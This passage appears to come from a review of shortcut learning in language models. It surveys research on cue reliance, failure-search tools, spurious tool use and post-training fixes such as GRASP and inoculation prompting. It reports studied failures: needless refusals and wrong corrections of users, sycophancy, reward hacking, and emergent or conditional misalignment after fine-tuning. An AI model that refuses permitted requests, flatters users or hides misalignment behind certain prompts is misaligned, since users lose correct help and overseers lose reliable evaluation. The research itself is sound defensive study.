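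Shortcuts also become harder to test for. These models aren't trained on a single dataset from which examples can be held out, so there is no in-domain test set in the usual sense. The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a word accompanies a label, as Gururangan and colleagues did for SNLI. Outsiders instead have to change a suspected cue in the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

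### Cues in the prompt's examples

Suppose a prompt contains eight labelled film reviews, and the word "screenplay" appears in all four negative reviews and none of the positive ones. Two rules fit these examples equally well: judge the reviewer's opinion, or look for "screenplay".

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), Tang, Kong and colleagues planted a trigger, such as a particular word, in a prompt's examples of one label, then added the trigger to test inputs with a different label. The models often predicted the label that the trigger had appeared with in the prompt. Larger models were more likely to do so than smaller ones, which is surprising because larger fine-tuned models usually do better on tests such as HANS.

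One explanation is that the larger models were better at learning from prompts in general. A model that makes little use of the examples can't learn a misleading pattern from them. If this explanation is right, the result doesn't show that larger models understand the task less well. Nothing in the examples showed that the trigger was unreliable, either, although a person would know from experience that a single word rarely determines whether a review is favourable.

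In 2024 a different group, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, introduced Shortcut Suite in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* This broader set of tests covers six types of shortcut. Three are the HANS rules (lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent), and the others involve negation, position and writing style. Larger models again relied on shortcuts more than smaller ones, with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Models generally did worse with few-shot prompts than with zero-shot ones, perhaps because the examples introduce cues of their own.

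Asking a model to reason step by step before answering clearly reduced its reliance on shortcuts. Given "The doctor near the actor danced", a model that first writes down who danced is less likely to conclude that the actor did. Many newer models reason this way without being asked, so the 2024 results from models that answered directly probably overstate how much these newer models rely on shortcuts.

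The models were also often overconfident, especially on the examples with shortcuts. A user who checks only low-confidence answers would therefore miss many of the errors.

### Familiar puzzles with the difficulty removed

Cues from pretraining are harder to isolate, because nobody can retrain a leading model without particular web pages. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) studies them with 97 well-known logic puzzles and brainteasers, each edited as little as possible to make the answer obvious. For instance, a river-crossing puzzle would become trivial if the boat could carry everyone at once. The leading models of mid-2025 did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions.

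The natural explanation is that the wording of a famous puzzle is a biased feature that a model has learned to associate with the famous solution. But a model might also treat the edit as a typo and answer the original puzzle instead. That would still be a mistake, though a different one from missing the change. A prompt stating that the wording is deliberate would help to distinguish the two.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

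Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* by planting a correlation themselves. They tested whether a model can learn to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject area and then answer from the pattern instead of the meaning. A pattern here is a sequence of word types, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" has the same pattern as the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and they report a model that answered "France" to both.

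The training data consists of facts from Wikipedia that link two things, such as Paris and France. There are 17 kinds of fact, including country and genre, and each has its own sentence pattern. A country fact might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France." Genre facts are worded so that, "in the most straightforward terms", the subject "evidently shares an established relationship with" the object. The wording is deliberately vague because a phrase such as "is located in" would itself reveal the topic. The full set has 21,606 examples.

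Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on this data. They then asked for the same facts using either the familiar pattern or one from another area, such as the genre pattern for Paris and France. They also varied the words within each pattern. These are the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, as the share of facts it completed correctly:

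| Wording | Familiar pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same types | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the training wording, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the pattern came from another area. Model size made little difference. Accuracy fell by 0.51 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.41 for the one with 7 billion and 0.54 for the largest. Replacing the key words with antonyms had almost no effect as long as the pattern was familiar.

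The row for random words fits less well. If the sequence of word types were enough to trigger the answer, random words of the same types should work too, but accuracy dropped to 0.13, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not a typical example. Shaib and colleagues list high scores on both antonyms and random words as the mark of this shortcut. The answer therefore seems to depend on more than the grammatical pattern, perhaps on a fluent sentence or some of the original words.

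The vague wording also allows many true answers. "Marie Curie is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" could end with her birthplace, her occupation or her native language, and in the training data only the sentence pattern indicates which one is expected. A model that relies on the pattern is therefore using the best evidence available. When a prompt uses another area's pattern, some of the answers counted as wrong may be true facts of a different kind. The experiment shows convincingly that fine-tuning can tie a pattern to a subject area, but it is weaker evidence that a model would prefer the pattern when the words make the question clear.

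To look for the effect in models they had not trained, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of training data that inserts examples into fixed templates. They tried each example with every template for its task, and counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly and unfamiliar otherwise. They then reworded the templates and compared the two groups. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet sentiment task, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy was 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's was 0.69 with familiar templates and 0.36 with unfamiliar ones.

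This comparison is close to circular. If a template confuses a model for any reason, such as its length or an ambiguous instruction, the model will get the original version wrong, and a version with a few synonyms will probably confuse it too. The gap would then appear even without any link between grammar and subject area. In addition, GPT-4o scored 0.89 on an inference task when antonyms were substituted into the familiar templates, but only 0.44 with synonyms. Both versions keep the pattern, so reliance on the pattern can't explain the difference.

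Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could confirm only that OLMo 2 had trained on these templates. They did not test reasoning models. The experiment with the planted correlation is the stronger part of the work. The claim about existing models needs to be tested without using a model's own errors to define the groups.

### True sums that a model rejects

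When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that the sum was wrong, then gave 5+8=13 as the right answer. The model could evidently produce the correct sum, so arithmetic was not the problem. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that something about the question's phrasing triggers a habit of correcting the user.

They trace such failures to how developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks. One chunk is used to train the model to write code, another to refuse harmful requests and another to push back against false claims. Each contains examples of when to use a behaviour but few of when not to. If the questions in a chunk share some feature, such as a format or a formal tone, the model can learn to produce the behaviour whenever that feature appears. The same mechanism led earlier models to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction,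 but here the cue triggers a whole way of responding instead of a label.

Nobody can list all these cues in advance, so Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF. It needs no access to a model's weights or training data and works in rounds:

1. The researchers describe a type of failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user.
2. SURF picks up to five attributes from a long list, such as "The query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. Each round typically produces 360 prompts.
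3. The model under test answers, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and uses them to choose attributes for the next round.

The weight of an attribute $a$ in the next round is

$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of saved prompt $j$, $A_j$ is its set of attributes, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the attribute is in the set and 0 otherwise. Suppose SURF has saved three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 40. If the first two ask for a yes or no answer and only the third mentions history, the weights of these attributes are 170 and 40. The next round will draw the yes-or-no attribute about four times as often.

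The table shows what share of 75 prompts from the end of each search led to a failure. "Task focus" means attending to a technical request and ignoring something more important, such as the user's distress.

| Model | Needless refusal | Task focus | Wrong correction | Needless code | Needless maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 12% | 52% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 91% | 39% | 15% | 0% |
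| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 39% | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 63% | 23% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 88% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 60% | 13% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 100% | 85% | 47% | 13% |

These percentages come from a directed search and are not failure rates in ordinary use. With 360 prompts a round, 20 rounds and 15 parallel searches, SURF can try up to 108,000 prompts. Even without steering, it could fill all 75 places with failures if one prompt in 1,440 caused a failure. A figure of 100% therefore means that such failures exist and SURF can find them. A low figure may mean only that this search missed them.

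In Murray and colleagues' results, needless refusals average 73% across the seven models, task focus 65%, and wrong corrections 33%. The paper nevertheless names wrong corrections and needless refusals as the most frequent failures.

The failures are repeatable. The researchers took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except in the maths category, the models still failed in tens of percent of cases on average, only slightly less often than with the original wording. A user who wrote such a prompt would therefore have a fair chance of seeing the failure.

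### From a failure back to the training data

Because finding a cause requires the training data, Murray and colleagues turned to Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 made from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with all its post-training data. In their tracing program, TURF, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. TURF groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a failure, it finds the 1,000 response descriptions in the training data that best match what went wrong, and counts how often each cluster appears among the prompts those responses answered. The suspected trigger is the most frequent cluster that also describes the failing prompt.

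Tülu 3 sometimes answers a question about language with code if the question uses elaborate vocabulary. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 closest matches had formal, elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

A small share of the training data can be enough to create a shortcut. Only 220 of about 940,000 training prompts teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, yet it sometimes names Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models. The number of examples may matter less here than the lack of counterexamples, since a model that rarely sees questions about who made other models gets little training in telling them apart from questions about itself.

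TURF's counts are only suggestive evidence that the cues affect answers, because an attribute common throughout the data will also be common among the matches. Two experiments with altered questions give better evidence.

In the first, the researchers added LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, to maths questions without changing their meaning. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of prompts use LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of responses use a Python program for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run that program, so it makes up the output. Adding LaTeX increased its use of the program by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The habit persisted after a later stage of training that rewarded correct maths answers.

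In the second experiment, researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the headings and layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which had different training data, changed little. Step-by-step reasoning reduced reliance on shortcuts in Shortcut Suite, but a surface cue could stop Tülu 3 from reasoning this way.

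The strongest evidence comes from changing the training data. About 11,000 of Tülu 3's training prompts teach it to disagree with users when appropriate, and around 250 of these ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject questions of this form even when the premise was true. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had invented it.

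Murray and colleagues trained versions of the model with different numbers of these false questions and of true ones with correct answers. Removing false questions reduced the wrong denials, and so did adding true ones. A modest number of true questions made a large difference, as a few hundred counterexamples did in MNLI. Leaving out the whole set of 11,000 examples lowered the rate further, which suggests that training the model to disagree in general had made the wrong denials more likely. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so correcting the shortcut did not remove the behaviour that the examples were meant to teach.

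These data changes involved only training on example answers. Preliminary results suggest that later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, can weaken or strengthen the habits. The same kind of imbalance could plausibly have caused Haiku 4.5's answer about 5+8, but Tülu 3's data can't confirm this.

### Agents that search the web for no reason

Reinforcement learning can also create a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied an agent that can search the web or run Python code while working on a question. Training rewarded the agent only for a correct final answer. A needless search doesn't lower the reward as long as the agent ignores the result, so the usual accuracy score can miss the shortcut completely.

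The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 maths problems from DeepMath, where running code should help. In each experiment, Yang and colleagues added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The cues were a made-up web index number, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. After training, they gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue and recorded how often it searched. GSM8K is a separate set of school-level maths problems.

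| Cue | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index number | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Answer tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The largest effect was a rise of 39.2 percentage points in searches on GSM8K. Agents trained without a cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when one appeared, so the effect came from training with the cue. The needless searches barely changed accuracy on GSM8K when the cue was the web index number (from 84.4% to 83.0%), but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6% when the cue was the answer tags.

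In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues added cues associated with programming to the maths problems, but the agent did not start running needless code on the factual ones. They argue that the agent had learned to use search well but had made no progress with code, so it had no reliable habit for the cue to trigger. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that agents may become more prone to these shortcuts as they improve.

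The reward scheme suggests a narrower explanation. The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the agent attempt each question several times (eight here) and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose four attempts use search and three of them are right, while only one of the four without search is right. The average score is 0.5 and the searching attempts average 0.75, so training reinforces searching on prompts like this one, which contain the cue. If running code doesn't improve the score, training doesn't reinforce it. Learning the cue would then depend on how much a tool raises the reward during training, rather than on the agent's competence. An agent that already searched perfectly before training would have little to gain and might not learn the cue at all. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because search was both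 the tool that the agent learned and the one that raised the reward.

The cue's meaning also matters. When Yang and colleagues attached the programming cues to the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The model apparently already linked words such as "reference" and "web index" with searching, and training built on that link.

They also weakened the correlation by adding the answer-tag instruction to some maths problems. The cue still raised needless searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points when 80% of the questions containing it were factual, but the effect was zero at 70%. This apparent threshold is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run, and the difference was 2.1 points even at 50%, where the cue carried no information. The agent was a fairly small model, Qwen2.5 7B, trained for 30 steps. The results show that rewarding final answers can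 produce this shortcut, but not how often it happens in larger agents with more varied training.

### Which findings still hold

Language models change so quickly that a shortcut may disappear soon after researchers describe it. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared its size in September 2026 with the original. A finding counts as expired if no more than a fifth of the effect remains. For example, if a cue originally lowered accuracy by 20 points, the finding expires once the drop shrinks to 4 points.

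By this standard, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger. Most of the expired findings concern failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. In 2023, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake, whereas recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent any.

Several of the findings concern surface cues, or something close to them:

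| Finding | Type of cue | Result in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Models miss facts in the middle of a long text | Position | Expired |
| Models prefer abstracts written by AI | Probably style | Expired, with the trend reversing |
| Models acting as judges prefer longer answers | Length | Weakened |
| Models acting as judges prefer their own answers | Possibly style | Strengthened |
| Models give more praise to what the user already prefers | The user's stated preference | Strengthened |

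The preference for longer answers is the clearest shortcut of the five, since length often accompanies quality but doesn't guarantee it. It is less certain that the others are shortcuts. For example, a model may favour its own answers because it recognises their style, or because it makes the same mistakes when judging as when writing. The table suggests that cues which interfere with finding a correct answer have less effect as models improve, while those that affect a judgement of quality can last, perhaps because there is no clear right answer for training to reward. Five findings are too few to establish this, and most of the findings about models as judges stopped holding or weakened.

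The results on prompt examples and Shortcut Suite date from 2023 and 2024, so the effects they report are probably smaller in current models. That would match Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's finding that recent models can still use the old inference cues but seldom need them when a sentence is intact. The claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts is especially doubtful now, because it is based on comparisons of model sizes within older generations.

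Experiments that plant a cue during training concern what training does to a model, so a newer assistant that passes the same test wouldn't refute them. Testing them again would mean repeating the training with a newer model. This matters especially for the work on tool use, which appeared in September 2026 but used a model from 2024.

Retesting a newer model with only the original prompts could be misleading for the failures that SURF found. A developer can fix the "Is 5+8=13?" error with a few balanced examples, and the finding would then count as outdated even if new post-training data had introduced other cues. A fair retest would run the whole search again on the newer model.

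## 2025 to 2026: Preventing shortcuts during post-training

Some earlier debiasing methods depend on a short list of labels. FairFlow, for example, trains a classifier to give every label the same probability when its input is damaged. An assistant that writes free text chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and making every token equally likely would produce gibberish. The nearest equivalent would be to train the assistant to say that it can't tell when its input is damaged. Product of experts has a similar problem, because it would need a bias-only model that predicts every token of an answer from the cue alone.

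Other parts of the earlier methods carry over more easily. Developers can still add counterexamples, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu 3's questions about inventors. They can also reduce the influence of some examples, because every training answer still has a loss and a gradient. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses gradients to find the reasoning examples that teach shortcuts. The gradients of these examples agree poorly with those that improve performance on validation data, and they concentrate on the tokens of the final answer. The method then changes how these examples affect training. It presumably works only if the validation data lacks the shortcut, since otherwise learning the shortcut would improve validation performance too.

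### Three training methods on spurious data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three common post-training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
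- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs, only a label for each answer that marks it as good or bad.

They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets with planted patterns. Each dataset had one version with 10% spurious examples and another with 90%. The tasks were school maths problems, questions about a passage, and writing under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. Some patterns were irrelevant features of the good answers, such as a date. Others narrowed the range of answers, as in one maths dataset where the spurious examples all had answers between 1 and 5, which could require an extra instruction such as "divide it by 20.0".

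The table shows average accuracy over the three models for six of the datasets, first with 10% spurious examples and then with 90%.

| Task and pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, good answers contain a common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Maths, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Passage, good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
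| Passage, answer appears late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Passage, good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
| Writing, vocabulary of three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 38.4% → 39.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO often do better on maths, while SFT often does better on questions about a passage. This is true of the overall scores, but not of the changes in accuracy when spurious data was added. SFT lost the most accuracy on the passage questions, with a drop of almost 36 points when most of the good answers were "no answer". On maths problems with a narrow range of answers, SFT gained more than 10 points.

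The experiment has no version with 0% spurious data and no scores for the untrained models, so we can't tell whether a model resisted a shortcut or just learned little. With 10% spurious data, DPO and KTO scored between 30.2% and 31.1% on every passage dataset, whatever the pattern. Scores this uniform suggest that the training barely changed how the models answered. SFT also ran for three passes over the data at a higher learning rate, while DPO and KTO ran for one. Part of the apparent robustness of DPO and KTO may therefore come from weaker training.

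### GRASP: blocking one direction of change

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a trait that all the examples share. A model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as shortcut learning. The examples read as if a malicious person wrote them, and a model can fit them partly by adopting that malicious persona everywhere. The paper's method, GRASP, tries to find the unwanted trait without anyone naming it first.

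GRASP uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a simple change, $\Delta W$, to each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this change into separate directions, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each term detects one pattern, $v$, in a layer's input and adds another, $u$, to its output. The singular value $\sigma$ measures the strength of the term. The method has three steps:

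1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, save the top pair, $u_1$ and $v_1$, as the suspected shortcut, and discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing the part of each gradient $G$ that lies along the saved direction:

$$G \leftarrow G - \langle G,\, u_1 v_1^\top \rangle\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the results. If $u_1$ and $v_1$ are both (1, 0), for example, their outer product is a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A gradient with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3) then becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 3). The second round of training can't change the top left weight, so whatever pretraining stored there remains. This method is gentler than deleting a concept from the model's activations, which also removes any legitimate use of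 it.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the top direction matches the unwanted trait under three assumptions:

- The trait changes the weights in the same direction in every example.
- The task is varied, so what the model learns about it spreads over many directions.
- The original model did not expect the trait to accompany the task, so the trait produces much larger gradients than the task does.

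Let $m$ measure how closely the top direction matches the trait's true direction, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. Let $s$ be the average size of the trait's gradient, $t$ the size of the average task gradient, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. With enough data,

$$m \ge 1 - \frac{2t}{s\sqrt{r}}$$

If the task gradient is half the size of the trait gradient and spreads over 25 directions, the right side is 0.8. If the task gradient lies in a single direction, the right side is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

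So on a narrow task, the top direction may be the task itself, and GRASP would block the learning that developers want. The third assumption fails when the model already expects the trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues don't see this as a limitation, since the theorem then identifies nothing. However, the algorithm still removes the top direction. They suggest inspecting the direction before removing it and checking for a clear gap between the first and second singular values, though a gap shows only that one direction dominates, not that it is spurious.

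The assumptions fit a persona better than they fit the classic dataset cues. MNLI, for example, has many weak cues, and probably none of them would dominate the weight change. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) places shortcuts at the other end of the spectrum, among the weaker directions.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets. In the first two, the task was a narrow bad behaviour, because they wanted to see whether a model could learn it without becoming malicious in general.

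| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, ordinary | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% of answers misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% of answers misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Political score of 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

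The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. With those included, the misalignment rate for insecure code was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and still zero with GRASP. The best earlier method in the comparison, which needs labels for the unwanted concept, left 0.5% of coherent answers misaligned and had a task score of 84.8%.

GRASP scored 92.3%, which is 98% of the ordinary model's score, but it took three training passes, compared with about two for the ordinary model. After two passes, GRASP scored 86.2%. Blocking the direction therefore seems to make the model learn the task more slowly, though a third pass made up most of the difference. GRASP also requires fine-tuning the model twice.

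In the political test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on finance posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning, and then answered questions on topics such as immigration and gun control. GRASP cut the drift to the right by more than half. However, the model scored 0.336 on politics and 1.69 on financial advice before fine-tuning, which made both scores worse, and GRASP only limited the damage. This test can't show whether GRASP preserves a useful new skill, because the model didn't gain one.

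### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts to include a request for the unwanted behaviour, but leaves the training answers unchanged. After training, users give the model ordinary prompts. Two groups published the idea under the same name in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned to do both. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered ordinary prompts in English and still often used capitals, the behaviour meant to be kept. However, it used capitals less than it did without inoculation. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B did not show this reduction.

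This probably works for a reason similar to product of experts. With the instruction in the prompt, the model already gives Spanish a high probability, so Spanish answers produce little loss and change the weights little. The instruction acts like a bias-only model, which accounts for the unwanted part of the answer during training and is removed afterwards.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, put this into a rough formula. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the original model shows a trait, $T_s$ how strongly it shows the trait when instructed to, and $T^*$ the level in the training answers. After inoculated training, the level under an ordinary prompt is about

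$$T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose the three levels are 10, 80 and 90 on a scale of 100, and $k$ is 1. Ordinary training would raise the trait from 10 to 90, but inoculated training raises it only to 20. The same formula applies to wanted traits, so an instruction that also brings out the wanted skill will prevent the model from learning it. In one test, asking for playful answers stopped GPT-4.1 mini from learning playfulness but also stopped it from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

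Wichers and colleagues also tested a spurious correlation of the kind earlier debiasing methods addressed. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. They reversed this pattern in the test set. In the inoculation prompt, they stated the cue, for example: "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

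The best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost by training on the spurious data. Instructions that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt. The method also worked when the cue was a mention of food. The accuracy scores come from the reversed test set, so they don't measure how much inoculation lowers accuracy on reviews like those in the training data. When Wichers and colleagues trained on data without the spurious correlation, the inoculation prompt did not significantly lower accuracy.

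Like the methods of 2019, inoculation requires someone to name the shortcut in advance. Its effectiveness can also depend on small details of wording. In a test on agreeing with users' wrong answers, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective. Developers can choose a prompt by checking how strongly it brings out the shortcut before training. In the restaurant experiment, the strength of this effect had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the prompt worked. But some models don't follow the instruction at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) finds that prompts often fail to bring out misaligned behaviour, possibly because the models refuse harmful requests, and proposes trained adapters instead.

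A more serious problem is that the model may still learn the shortcut but use it only under certain prompts, so a test that uses only ordinary prompts would miss it. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated restaurant model to rely on ambiance, it did so more than a model trained without inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, inoculated while training on insecure code, still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tests a variant of the method, a cue about being in a simulation raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.43.

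One response is to inoculate only the examples that show the unwanted trait and train on clean ones with ordinary prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) finds that this depends on sorting the data accurately. Unwanted answers left among the clean examples made the trait more common at every error rate tested, while inoculating clean examples by mistake had little effect.

### When consistency keeps the shortcut

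Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers to related inputs or across several attempts at the same input. It needs few labels, which makes it attractive for free text. Divergence-based regularization used the same principle when it trained a classifier to keep its prediction after the most influential words were removed from the input. However, a model can also be consistent by using the same shortcut every time.

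Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, taught models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was sycophancy, defined here as confirming whatever the user says. The training data contained maths problems to which the user always proposed the right answer, so agreeing with the user was a shortcut that worked on all of them but would fail when a user made a mistake.

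Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. Activation consistency training, which makes the model's internal activations for a prompt with a misleading cue match those for a plain version, increased sycophancy the most, by an average of 18.8 percentage points. The method usually relies on the model behaving well on the plain prompt, but these models had often learned to be sycophantic there too. Across the Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in those with only pretraining and hardly changed in those that had already been through post-training.

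Africa and Mani also planted the ambiance cue in restaurant reviews, where they found that consistency training had no systematic effect, reducing the fault in half of 173 runs. On average, activation consistency training increased the fault by 9.5 points, and a related method that matches outputs instead of activations reduced it by 13.2 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The study therefore shows that consistency training can strengthen a shortcut, but not that it usually does.

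Two other faults mostly became less common. Activation consistency training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is scored) by 55.2 points and emergent misalignment by 17.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it takes much the same form each time, while reward hacking varies. Their main results measure only the faults, not whether the models kept their accuracy on the original tasks.

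### Classifiers and corrections at test time

Older methods remain usable for the many applications that still need only a label. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) debiases small classifiers of film and business reviews that have learned to associate a topic, such as food, with a positive rating. GPT-4o first labels the topic of each review. CURE then trains a small network to change the classifier's representations until a topic classifier assigns roughly equal probability to every topic. FairFlow uses a similar uniform target, but for the answer instead of the topic. A second network is trained to rebuild the original representation, which makes the first less likely to discard useful content. Finally, a contrastive loss moves the representation used for the rating towards the version without the topic.

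The table shows average accuracy for three models. The out-of-domain reviews come from the same datasets but cover topics that predict the rating poorly.

| Dataset | In-domain, ordinary | In-domain, CURE | Out-of-domain, ordinary | Out-of-domain, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 86.6% | 88.0% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.8% | 95.0% | 89.3% | 91.4% |

Accuracy rose on both kinds of test, but the 10-point F1 gain on IMDB that the paper highlights applies only to RoBERTa. The other two models gained one and two points. CURE's two goals also conflict in principle. If the second network could rebuild the original representation perfectly, the topic would still be recoverable, and the first network would only have hidden it from one classifier. The adversarial methods of 2019 had the same weakness.

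Trajectory-guided steering changes a model's answers without training. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one word indicating the patient's gender, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

Their method checks which answer the model favours at an early layer and at the last one. If both layers favour the same answer and the preference grows clearly stronger, the method pushes the output towards that answer. If both favour "yes" but the preference does not grow enough, it pushes towards "no". Otherwise, it leaves the output alone. The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. Because most answers were already right, the net gain was 201 correct answers out of roughly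 17,000, or a little over one percentage point. The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. Hypertension had the largest drop (53.5% to 38.0%), but the share rose for two diseases.

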